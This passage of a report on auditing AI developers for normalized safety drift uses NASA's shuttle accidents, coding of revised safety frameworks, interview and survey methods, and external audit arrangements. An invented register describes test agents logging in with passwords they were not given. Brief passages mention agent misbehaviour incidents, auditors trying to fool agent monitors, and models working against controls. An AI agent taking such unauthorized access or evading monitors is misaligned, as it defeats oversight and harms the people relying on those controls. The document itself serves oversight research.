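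Auditors can also learn from how long a company takes to answer such a request. The Columbia investigators were surprised by how long NASA took to assemble trend data for them. If a developer needs weeks to list every closed case of one behaviour, its managers have probably not been looking at that list.

### How a warning shrinks on its way to managers

The engineers who assessed the damage to Columbia gave a 40-minute briefing, which managers then covered in three minutes at their meeting. The main problem was already hard to find on the engineers' own slides. One slide had the reassuring title "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", and only its last line gave the figures showing that the foam was hundreds of times larger than the test pieces behind the Crater equation.

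Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting information whose analysis appears in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report, suggested that a better title for the slide would have mentioned the "irrelevance of two models". He also counted six levels of headings and bullets organizing its 11 short sentences. The investigators wrote that a senior manager could easily have read the slide without realizing that lives were at risk. NASA officials repeatedly gave the investigators similar slides in place of technical reports.

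An auditor can check for drift by choosing one awkward test result and following it through the evaluator's report, the safety reviewers' summary, the executives' memo and the system card. The auditor notes the last document that mentions it and who wrote the next one. Summaries have to omit things, so an omission matters only if the missing fact could have changed the decision. Drafts of the system card help because reviewers' comments on them may explain why something was deleted. Removing details that would help an attacker is reasonable, but removing a mention of a failed check because it might confuse readers deserves a follow-up question.

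### Tracing one hazard

To look for a sequence, the auditor would work through five steps:

1. Choose one hazard and define it by what the model did.
2. Find its original baseline.
3. List every later decision to proceed, including releases where the behaviour appeared and nobody recorded a decision.
4. Code the main reason for each decision.
5. Add the planned launch date as it stood when people decided.

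Without an accident to identify a hazard, an auditor could sensibly compromise by tracing three behaviours: the one with the most closed cases, one that staff have complained about, and one chosen at random. The random choice guards against missing a problem that everyone at the company considers minor.

Auditors have to take the baseline from old documents. Zhu (2026) warns in *Silent Revision* that an auditor who works only from the current text "inherits every silent change as the new baseline". Without a written standard or recorded prediction, auditors have to use the first acceptance decision as the baseline.

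Four codes should cover most of the reasons:

- **New causal evidence:** staff found out why the behaviour occurred, and a test supports their explanation.
- **Added safeguard:** staff introduced a protection and tested it against this behaviour.
- **Past success:** the company accepted the behaviour before and nothing bad happened. NASA's hazard reports contained an example: "based on experience from previous flights this hazard is an 'Accepted Risk.'"
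- **Comparison with a predecessor:** the new model is no worse than the last one, or not much worse.

New evidence and a new safeguard are reasons that did not exist at the previous decision, whereas a company can reuse the other two indefinitely. Past success is still some evidence, since a company learns more from a thousand uneventful uses of a model than from none. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating earlier releases as precedent rather than proof. The codes show which kind of argument a company depends on, but the auditor still has to judge whether each argument was good.

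Coders should use only what people knew on the date of the decision. They should count a safeguard as "added" only once, and later decisions that rely on it need a fresh test. They should stop treating a causal explanation as valid when a new result contradicts it, as happened to Thiokol's theory of O-ring erosion in April 1985. Two people should code the files separately and report where they disagree, because a memo can often support more than one code.

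### A register of eight decisions

Suppose a developer tests its agents in 500 simulated office tasks. Under its first test plan, from January 2025, no agent may log in with a password it was not given, and staff must explain any such login before release. The following register is invented.

| Date | Forbidden logins in 500 runs | Decision and reason on file | Code | Days to planned launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
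| March 2025 | 2 | Release: staff had left a password in the test files, and a rerun without it produced no forbidden logins | New causal evidence | 38 |
| June 2025 | 3 | Release: a new filter blocked all three in a repeat test | Added safeguard | 31 |
| September 2025 | 5 | Release: the filter is in place and two earlier releases caused no harm | Past success | 12 |
| November 2025 | 6 | Release: about the same as the previous model | Predecessor | 9 |
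| March 2026 | No test | Raise the limit to 2 percent of runs: recent models exceeded zero without harm | Past success | 21 |
| March 2026 | 9 | Release: within the new limit, so no memo needed | None | 6 |
| June 2026 | 12 | Release: no statistically significant change from the previous model | Predecessor | 5 |
| August 2026 | 14 | Release: two logins got past the filter, but only to read files, and six earlier releases caused no harm | Past success | 3 |

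A reviewer who saw any one of these decisions alone might well approve it. The first is a model of good practice. The change of limit in March 2026 sounds realistic, because a standard of zero is hard to meet with any complex system. The statistical claim in June is true, since chance could easily account for the difference between 9 and 12.

The sequence is much harder to defend. The original plan required staff to explain every forbidden login, and they last did so in March 2025. Nothing after June 2025 rests on new evidence or a new safeguard. The higher limit also removed the need for a memo, so the company created the least paperwork for the model with the most forbidden logins so far. By August 2026 the filter had failed twice, and the company should have reconsidered every decision that depended on it. The increase from 2 logins to 14 is also unlikely to be chance, because a split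 that uneven would occur only about four times in 1,000 if the underlying rate had stayed the same.

A late date can be a coincidence, so the auditor should also check how close to launch the same managers were when they delayed a release or tightened a limit. The higher limit of March 2026 is more revealing because no test result forced the company to decide that day. Suppose the auditor finds in the test log that, a week earlier, an early version of the next model had produced eight forbidden logins, and the memo doesn't mention it. The auditor would have good reason to suspect that staff had adjusted the limit to fit the model.

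This doesn't prove that the later models were dangerous, since the newer tests might have contained more stray passwords for an agent to find. The developer could check by running the March 2025 model on the current test. If the June 2026 file had included that comparison, and the old model had also produced about 12 forbidden logins, the auditor would code the decision as based on new causal evidence, and the sequence would look much more like learning than drift.

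### What a random sample can find

A developer may close thousands of alerts a year, and no auditor can trace them all. Random sampling is a good way to check the general quality of the closures. If 5 percent of them are unsound, the probability that 59 randomly chosen files include at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95

so the auditor has about a 95 percent chance of drawing a bad one. This is the same arithmetic that limited what NASA could conclude from 24 safe flights. It assumes that the auditor recognizes an unsound closure on sight. An auditor who recognizes only half of them has about a 78 percent chance of finding one, and would need 119 files to get back to 95 percent.

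If the register's eight decisions were among 2,000 files, the same sample of 59 would have about a 79 percent chance of containing none of them and only about a 2 percent chance of containing two or more. An auditor who drew one would probably find it reasonable and move on.

A random sample of 59 of NASA's 3,233 waivers would have included about 21 that nobody had reviewed in ten years, so an auditor could have discovered the neglect in an afternoon. But any particular waiver had less than a 2 percent chance of being sampled. Sampling is therefore best for testing how carefully a company closes cases and for suggesting which hazard to trace. The auditor could also pull extra files from cases that staff closed fastest or in the week before a launch, as long as the audit report does not present them as typical.

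### Coding published policies for direction

Researchers have already applied part of this method to public documents. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and pointed out that outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies log and explain their changes. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorts OpenAI's rules by what they demand, encourage, allow or refuse. This is a useful way to measure how firm a promise is, but the paper covers only one version of the framework, so it cannot show whether the rules became firmer or weaker over time.

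Zhu's study measures the direction of change in 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven companies. It classifies each commitment as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document, or new. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. Zhu then checked whether a reader would have learned about the change from the company's own account of the revision.

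Three quarters of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. This somewhat overstates the decline, because Zhu coded commitments as weaker even if they also became stricter in some ways. Leaving out these mixed cases reduces the share to 70 percent. Both figures exclude 173 new commitments. If all of those counted as improvements, about 48 percent of the changes would be for the worse. Some new commitments may be trivial, so the true share is probably somewhere in between.

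The results on disclosure matter more to an auditor. For the eight revisions that a company had explained, the explanations omitted 30 percent of the material changes. For another 34 percent, they mentioned only the general type of commitment, or said that something had changed without saying how. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 made 86 material changes, and its explanation omitted 27 of them, so anyone who judges the revision from that explanation, however candid it seems, is working with an incomplete list.

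Google DeepMind's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research shows how a baseline can disappear. One version referred to progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. The 2x figure was only an example, but an auditor could have compared a measurement with it.

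Weakened commitments also lacked a clear explanation more often than strengthened ones (70 percent versus 52 percent). Zhu argues that structural secrecy cannot account for this difference, because division of labour would leave gaps in a changelog but would not explain why the gaps favour the company. Zhu prefers an older idea from organizational sociology, that organizations show outsiders a formal structure that differs from what they do. That would be closer to image management than to Vaughan's account. But Zhu does not infer intent, and notes that changelog writers may simply be keener on the measures they have just added.

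The coding has a serious weakness. Claude models did the first pass and all the reliability checks. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputes, and no other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic makes Claude and published more versions than any other company in the study, so human coders should repeat at least the coding of Anthropic's documents. When other Claude models coded a sample, their results matched Zhu's closely on whether a change was material but much less closely on whether the company had properly announced it. Auditors who code internal memos should expect similar disagreement about candour.

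Published policies also have little direct effect on most decisions. A company could leave its framework unchanged while staff relaxed the pass marks in its test plans. An auditor inside the company could apply Zhu's method to those plans, where a change of direction would have more immediate consequences. Using a program to mark every edit between two versions is safer than relying on a summary. In one Anthropic revision that Zhu traced in full, the marked-up text showed all five material changes, but the summaries did not clearly identify two of them.

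### Tidied files, chat messages and defensive writing

People can alter the record before an auditor sees it by writing a memo after the decision, deleting an awkward draft or replacing a document without changing its version number. Zhu found nine public framework files that companies had replaced this way, two of them with material changes. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document from its website, so readers can't check the document's list of changes against them. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on the company's archive alone, though neither case shows bad faith.

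Records are much harder to alter consistently across several independent systems than in one. The auditor can compare a memo's date with the software's edit history, the test log and the messages that announced the decision. Developers could make this check easier by regularly giving an outside party a cryptographic hash of each important file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the file. The outside party would not need to see the file itself. A hash would expose later tampering but not a memo that was misleading from the start.

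Real decisions often happen in chat. During Columbia's last flight, engineers at two NASA centers described their worries about the foam strike in emails that never reached the managers in charge. Someone who read only the managers' meeting records would have misjudged what people at NASA believed. An auditor should request the messages from a few days before and after each decision in the register, and look for the first one in which someone treats the outcome as settled. If that message predates the test results, the memo was written to justify a decision already made. Some messages will be missing because of the company's deletion rules, and some conversations will have left no written record.

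Defensive writing is the hardest problem because the audit itself can cause it. Staff who expect outsiders or lawyers to read their comments may write more cautiously or stop recording objections. Barkett and colleagues want every safety objection to receive a written answer and to reach someone outside the management chain under pressure to release. This would give dissent more weight, but it would also make objecting a more serious step, and some people would keep quiet. They also propose anonymous, no-fault incident reports, modelled on a system in US aviation, which would help with this reluctance.

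Defensive writing would do the most damage to the audit's coding of reasons, because staff could learn to describe every decision as resting on new evidence. Test results, planned launch dates and old pass marks are harder to disguise. Even with a carefully worded memo, the invented register would still show that forbidden logins rose from 2 to 14 and that the company raised the limit three weeks before a launch.

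## Interviews and surveys that would reveal drift

People who have normalized a departure from their own standard do not see it as a departure. If an auditor had asked Marshall's booster engineers in late 1984 whether the joint was safe to fly, most would probably have said yes and meant it, because they could cite a calculated limit and a laboratory test. Asking staff whether their company is careful mostly measures how they feel about their employer. Questions about particular events are more useful, because people can answer them accurately even if they haven't noticed anything wrong.

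### What to ask

An auditor can start by asking an evaluator which test result last surprised them. People who work with new models should see surprising results fairly often, so an evaluator who cannot remember one may have come to treat them as normal. The auditor then asks who heard about the result, how they explained it, and whether anyone tested the explanation. If the evaluator says "it does that all the time", the auditor can ask when people stopped reporting it.

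Interviewers next ask what would have stopped the last release. If the company had a real limit, several people should be able to name the same one. Richard Feynman tried something similar during the Challenger investigation. In his memoir *What Do You Care What Other People Think?* (1988), he describes asking three engineers and their manager, Judson Lovingood, to write down the chance that a main engine failure would cut a flight short. Two of the engineers put it at about 1 in 200 and the third at 1 in 300. Lovingood first wrote that he could not quantify it, then settled on 1 in 100,000 when Feynman pressed him. Because they wrote their answers separately, the engineers could not adjust theirs to match their manager's.

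Managers should also explain how they find out that someone disagrees with them. William Langewiesche's *Columbia's Last Flight* (2003) recounts an investigator asking this of Linda Ham, who had chaired the Mission Management Team. She said she learned of dissent when people came forward. The investigator asked what techniques she used to draw it out, and she had no answer.

New staff can say what struck them as odd before they got used to it. Richard Cook joined NASA headquarters as a budget analyst in July 1985 and asked engineers about the O-rings because repairs might cost money. Within weeks he wrote a memo warning that the seals were compromising flight safety and that a failure during launch would be catastrophic. Cook was not an engineer, and newcomers also find sensible practices odd when they don't know the reasons for them. The auditor should ask an experienced colleague to explain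 the practice and judge whether the explanation amounts to more than habit.

### Whom to interview

Structural secrecy means that no single group has all the information about a hazard, so the auditor needs to question people in several positions who dealt with it.

| Group | What they can describe | Why their account may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| On-call staff | What they did with recent alerts, and under what instructions | They remember dramatic nights better than routine closures |
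| Evaluators | Failed checks, and what later summaries left out | They may never have seen the release decision |
| Managers | Which facts reached them, and what limit they thought applied | They have the most practice at defending decisions |
| Recent joiners | What seemed strange, and who told them it was normal | They may not know the reasons for a practice |
| Recent leavers | What they would not say as employees | They may be aggrieved, out of date or bound by an agreement |

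The auditor should choose interviewees from complete staff lists, because a company that proposes them will tend to pick people who present it well. Suppose six of 60 on-call staff have seen a colleague close an alert against instructions. If the auditor interviews 12 of the 60 at random, there is about a 75 percent chance of including at least one of the six. Asking each interviewee who else would know about such cases improves the odds. The auditor should also let people volunteer, but keep their accounts separate from the random sample when estimating how common a problem is.

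### Comparing accounts of one decision

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident interviewed more than 160 people and collected almost 12,000 pages of transcript. Some of its most useful testimony came from asking several people about the same event. For example, two Marshall managers left the same call with different ideas of whether Thiokol wanted a delay.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board often interviewed people about documents it had found. During the flight, NASA engineer Rodney Rocha wrote an email saying it was wrong, and close to irresponsible, to refuse to seek pictures of the wing, but he never sent it. When investigators asked why, he said he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. Other engineers who had assessed the damage told investigators they had feared ridicule. The draft showed that Rocha had objected, but investigators had to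 interview him to learn why he hadn't sent it.

The Challenger commission took much of its testimony in public, while the Columbia investigators promised confidentiality to the people they interviewed. Confidentiality probably made witnesses more candid, but it also prevented outsiders from checking the Board's interpretation of the testimony. An auditor inside an AI company will usually have to accept the same trade-off.

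The invented register of forbidden logins shows how the comparison could work at an AI developer. In March 2026 that company raised its limit on these logins from zero to 2 percent of test runs. Before showing anyone the memo, the auditor asks each person involved, separately, who proposed the change and when they first heard of it. Suppose an evaluator recalls a manager asking for a limit that the next model could meet, while the manager recalls evaluators complaining that zero was unrealistic. Both could be telling the truth, but the messages from that month would show which request came first. The auditor can then return to each person with the document that conflicts with their memory.

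Interviewers can learn more from disagreement about the rule itself than from disagreement about who said what. At Thiokol, even the engineer who wrote the rationale for the joint's waiver was wrong about the joint's rating. If half of a developer's evaluators think the limit is zero and the other half think it is 2 percent, the written limit probably isn't guiding their decisions.

### Safety-culture surveys

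Auditors can interview dozens of people and survey thousands. The nuclear industry has the longest experience of combining the two methods, since international investigators began writing about "safety culture" after the 1986 Chernobyl accident. The International Atomic Energy Agency's guide *Performing Safety Culture Self-assessments* (2016) recommends combining questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and document review. Assessors first describe how people behave and what they seem to assume, and only then compare this with an ideal. That order suits an audit for drift, because staff who know the official ideal can recite it. Observation helps for the same reason, because an auditor who sits in on a release meeting can see what happens when someone raises a doubt.

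After the Columbia accident, NASA hired the consulting firm Behavioral Science Technology to survey its culture. In early 2004 the firm invited all of NASA's civil servants to answer a questionnaire, compared the scores with those of other organizations, and interviewed staff at several centers. NASA scored well on teamwork and relations within work groups, and lowest on upward communication and on whether people felt the organization supported them. The firm concluded that staff were strongly committed to safety in principle but did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management.

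This fits what the Columbia investigators had found, but the survey had two weaknesses as a test for drift. First, a little under half of the workforce replied. If half of a workforce responds and 80 percent of those people feel free to speak up, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 40 to 90 percent. Second, agency-wide scores hide small groups. If 40 of 9,000 respondents have come to accept a dangerous anomaly, their answers barely change the average. Reporting results by team would help, although in a team of five everyone can guess who gave the bad score.

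*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) examined whether such scores are related to safety. The study used questionnaires from 2,876 employees at 63 nuclear sites, nearly all of those in the country. The researchers averaged each site's answers on aspects of culture, such as management's commitment to safety and people's willingness to raise concerns. They compared these averages with measures of plant performance, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, from around the time of the survey and from the following year. Sites with better scores tended to perform better, but the relationships were generally modest and depended on the measure.

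With 63 sites, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the usual level. Even at a correlation of 0.3, the culture scores would account for only 9 percent of the variation in performance (0.3² = 0.09). A study that tests many correlations will also find a few significant ones by chance.

A correlation also cannot show which way the influence runs. Good culture may prevent shutdowns, or frequent shutdowns may make staff think worse of their managers. Better funding could improve both the scores and the plant's performance. Comparing the scores with the next year's performance helps a little, but a plant that does badly one year often does badly the next for the same reasons.

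The study also measured fairly ordinary problems, and a plant can score well on such measures while a serious problem grows. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which the regulator had considered a good performer, discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid.

There are too few frontier AI developers to repeat the nuclear study across companies. A survey could still compare teams within one company, or the same team before and after a rushed release. It would work best if it asked about recent events, such as whether the respondent has seen a failed check explained away in the past six months. An auditor could use low scores to decide where to interview, but a high score could come from a contented team that has normalized the problem.

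### What departing employees can tell an auditor

People who leave a company can speak more freely than those who stay, but the leavers who go public are not typical. Suppose 100 people leave and ten of them are alarmed about safety. If half of the alarmed leavers publish something, and only three of the other 90 do, five of the eight public statements will be alarming even though only 10 percent of leavers were alarmed. Agreements that silence critics have the opposite effect, so counting resignation essays is a poor way to estimate how widespread a concern is. The auditor should get the full list of leavers and choose some at random to interview.

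Employees leave AI developers for different reasons. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over advertising in ChatGPT. That may be a good reason to leave, but it isn't evidence about failed checks.

David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, published in early October 2026, is more relevant. By his own account, quoted by thezvi, he led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches, so he should know a good deal about which findings reached the system cards. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out that he is neither a programmer nor a data scientist, so he may have less direct knowledge of how engineers handled alerts. He doesn't seem to have written out of spite. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*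 (2026) quotes him describing his former colleagues as smart people who "try to make good choices", much as Vaughan described NASA's engineers.

His main complaint was about "iterative deployment", OpenAI's name for releasing systems and fixing problems as they emerge. According to Mint, he traced this approach to "unimpeded optimism". In the interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (WBOI, 2026), he said the practice had worked well for chatbots, but argued that agents acting in the world need much more rigor and redundancy than OpenAI's models needed even a few months earlier.

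Taken literally, this describes a company that kept its old methods while its products became more dangerous, which is a serious accusation but not by itself evidence of drift. An auditor would want Robinson to name a finding that would have delayed an early launch but did not delay a later one.

His colleagues' responses, also collected by thezvi, help with that distinction. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the critique "substantial and correct" and wrote that practices that worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. A concession from someone still at the company is stronger evidence than agreement from a rival, and this one supports the reading that OpenAI failed to adapt. Miles Brundage, a former employee, came closer to describing drift. He regretted helping to popularize the term "iterative deployment" because people had treated it as license to be sloppy,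 and he objected to releasing products with flaws the company knew about when doing so did not speed up learning. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon answered that the practice had been "a massive success", since it was how people would have found out if further scaling was too dangerous.

An auditor could test both views by listing the releases with known flaws and asking what OpenAI learned from each that it could not have learned beforehand. If the answer is usually "nothing", Brundage's view is right.

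OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The pauses since July support that statement, but they don't address Robinson's more specific criticisms. For instance, he wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. OpenAI could check this against its personnel records.

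According to Talking Points Memo, someone who works at a company for three years tends to absorb its assumptions. Even a harsh critic may therefore leave out the habits an auditor most wants to hear about, because they still seem ordinary. Auditors should ask people who leave to describe a routine week as well as their grievances.

### Fear, confidentiality and rehearsed answers

Thiokol sidelined Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly after they told the Challenger commission that they had opposed the launch. The commission's chairman objected publicly, and Thiokol later put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint. Both men had national publicity and the support of a presidential commission, which an AI company employee who talks to a private auditor would lack.

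AI employees have also had financial reasons to keep quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the risks that worried the signatories involved legal conduct.

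Newer protections cover only part of this gap. California's AI safety law, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer on another team who finds a problem may not be covered. The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation or a security vulnerability. It would also make it a violation for a company to fail to respond appropriately to a specific danger. The bill was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

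The California law and the federal bill mainly cover reports made to government or within the company. A conversation with an auditor the company hired may not qualify, so the audit contract has to protect the staff being interviewed. It should release them from confidentiality for the interviews, forbid retaliation, and keep managers and company lawyers out of the room and away from the notes. Interviewing more people than necessary makes it harder to guess who said what.

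For sensitive survey questions, the auditor can use randomized response, a technique that the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965. In a simple version, each person privately tosses a coin before answering whether they have held back a safety concern in the past six months. Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly. A yes then incriminates nobody. If *p* is the true share who held back, the expected share of yes answers is

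*y* = ½ + *p*/2

so *p* = 2*y* − 1. If 60 percent of 200 people say yes, the estimate is that 20 percent held back a concern. The price of privacy is precision, as the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 6 to 34 percent.

Coached answers are harder to deal with. If several people use the same unusual phrase, a lawyer may have briefed them all, or they may have read the same memo. The auditor can ask for details that a briefing would probably omit, such as what someone was doing when the alert arrived and whom they messaged first, and check the answers against the logs. Holding the interviews close together also leaves people less time to compare answers.

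### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around 1 October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account. It says the company suspected them of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with him to disappear. The company dismissed all three a week later. They deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to the press.

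Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* reports that each of the three described a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak says he heard that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but received nothing in writing. Balesni says it was for speaking too much to outside safety organizations. Wang says it was for accessing an executive's email. She says she opened it by mistake, through access left over from recruiting work, and reported it within minutes.

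OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three fired safety researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings had nothing to do with raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They also mentioned, but did not describe, a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had disclosed. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the use of Signal was unapproved but was not the only reason, and that the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself. These statements don't make clear what Wang did wrong.

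The public evidence cannot show who is right. A company might keep good grounds private for legal reasons, but it would also have strong reason to be vague if it had retaliated. All three researchers had criticized the industry publicly, but so had many colleagues who kept their jobs. The researchers say that nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed a petition in July for an industry-wide slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Fired researchers accuse OpenAI of ‘chilling’ safety efforts*.

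There were earlier disputes too. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 the company fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The repetition is troubling, but outsiders hear mainly about disputed dismissals.

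An auditor would ask for the rules on outside contacts as they stood in August, the authorization that Balesni says he had to speak with Greenblatt, and the investigation file. In their open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers say they acted "within the working norms of the time". If many employees used Signal with outsiders and managers knew, everyday practice had drifted from the policy, and OpenAI would have to explain why it enforced the policy against these three. If it had disciplined others for the same conduct, retaliation would be a less likely explanation.

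The dismissals could make audits harder even if they were justified. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is an interested party reporting what others told him, but the fear is plausible when staff don't know which conduct got the three fired. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the letter asked OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organizations. An auditor could compare the number of written safety objections from staff in the months before and after October 2026. A fall would be as ambiguous as the drop in NASA's anomaly reports, so the auditor would need confidential interviews to interpret it.

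## What current audits of AI developers can see

An auditor can trace a hazard through old files and question staff about it only if the company or a law allows it. The histories of NASA and OpenAI suggest six conditions for detecting drift:

1. Past records, including closed cases and superseded rules, because each decision can look reasonable when the sequence does not.
2. Private access to staff whom the auditor chooses.
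3. Repeated visits, so that the auditor can see whether last year's exception has become this year's rule.
4. A fixed original baseline, which the company cannot replace by revising its policy.
5. Freedom to publish, including freedom to say what the company withheld.
6. Someone who must respond. NASA's advisory panel was right about the shuttle in 1985, but nobody had to act on its warning.

None of the arrangements below clearly meets all six. Most of their designers had other questions in mind, such as how dangerous a model is or whether a developer follows its published policy.

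### Proposals, pilots and laws

The most detailed plan, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), is still a proposal. It describes four levels of audit. At the first, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system and largely take the company's word for the rest. A second-level audit takes months, also covers the company's practices and might cost $1 million or more. At the third level, auditors stay for years and may examine any decision, and at the fourth they could catch deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and consider the third and fourth not yet feasible.

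For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents could start running inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it also received private information, such as how the companies themselves used AI agents.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let "embedded" outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge. By mid-October six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced narrower pilots with METR and three other organizations. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the pilots but argued that they fell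 short of Altman's pledge.

OpenAI said the pilots also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September and agreed to independent outside audits, but the accord is voluntary.

Illinois is the first US state to require such audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. Auditors must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law, Becoming First State to Mandate Independent Third-Party* (2026). The requirement to follow accepted standards may be hard to apply, because Brundage and colleagues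 found no accepted criteria for frontier AI that are detailed enough.

California passed two laws in September 2026. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates a voluntary scheme in which a state agency designates "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems. The agency has until the start of 2028 to set up the scheme, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, as CIO Dive reports. The laws may produce better auditors, but developers don't have to give them access.

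The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct powers over general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access to the model, including its source code.

### Which records and which staff

An audit at the second level of the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal would meet the first two conditions fairly well. Auditors would see records of governance decisions and past incidents, and would interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams about how they make decisions in practice. But they would still work from samples, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that auditors could miss problems in any process they did not sample. The shuttle's booster joint was one entry on a very long list, so such an auditor might well have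 missed it.

For the Frontier Risk Report, companies privately told METR about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved, which gave METR cases that outsiders had not seen. But company staff can only report what they still regard as an incident, and drift would show up mainly in the cases they no longer report. A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to disable or fool the software that monitors its agents. This was a good test of the monitors, but it could not show how staff respond to alerts.

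METR's access at Anthropic is now much broader. Its six evaluators can use internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with the evaluators as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The evaluators still have no access to customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information could matter for drift, because if lawyers direct the review of an incident, the best account of why staff decided to continue may be privileged.

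OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers' controls, will have six people inside the company for four months. They may see training data, code and unfinished versions of models, but only for agreed models, periods and questions. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees they may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names, and follow-up questions about confidential matters must go through the company. OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it just because it is unfavourable.

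These limits are reasonable for a study of whether models resist control, but they would not suit a study of OpenAI's managers, because the managers could choose the witnesses. The nonprofit Transluce may come closer to a governance audit. It starts with a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests and plans a 2027 study of how the company uses such results to decide whether a model is ready for release.

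According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Illinois law gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. A developer could argue that a test plan from three years ago isn't necessary for judging compliance today. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has a similar gap. It calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out, does not define the term.

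### Complying with a policy that has moved

Illinois requires each large developer to publish a safety framework and update it every year. The auditor must report whether the developer complied with the section of the law on these frameworks (DLA Piper, 2026). A company could pass every year while its standards steadily loosened.

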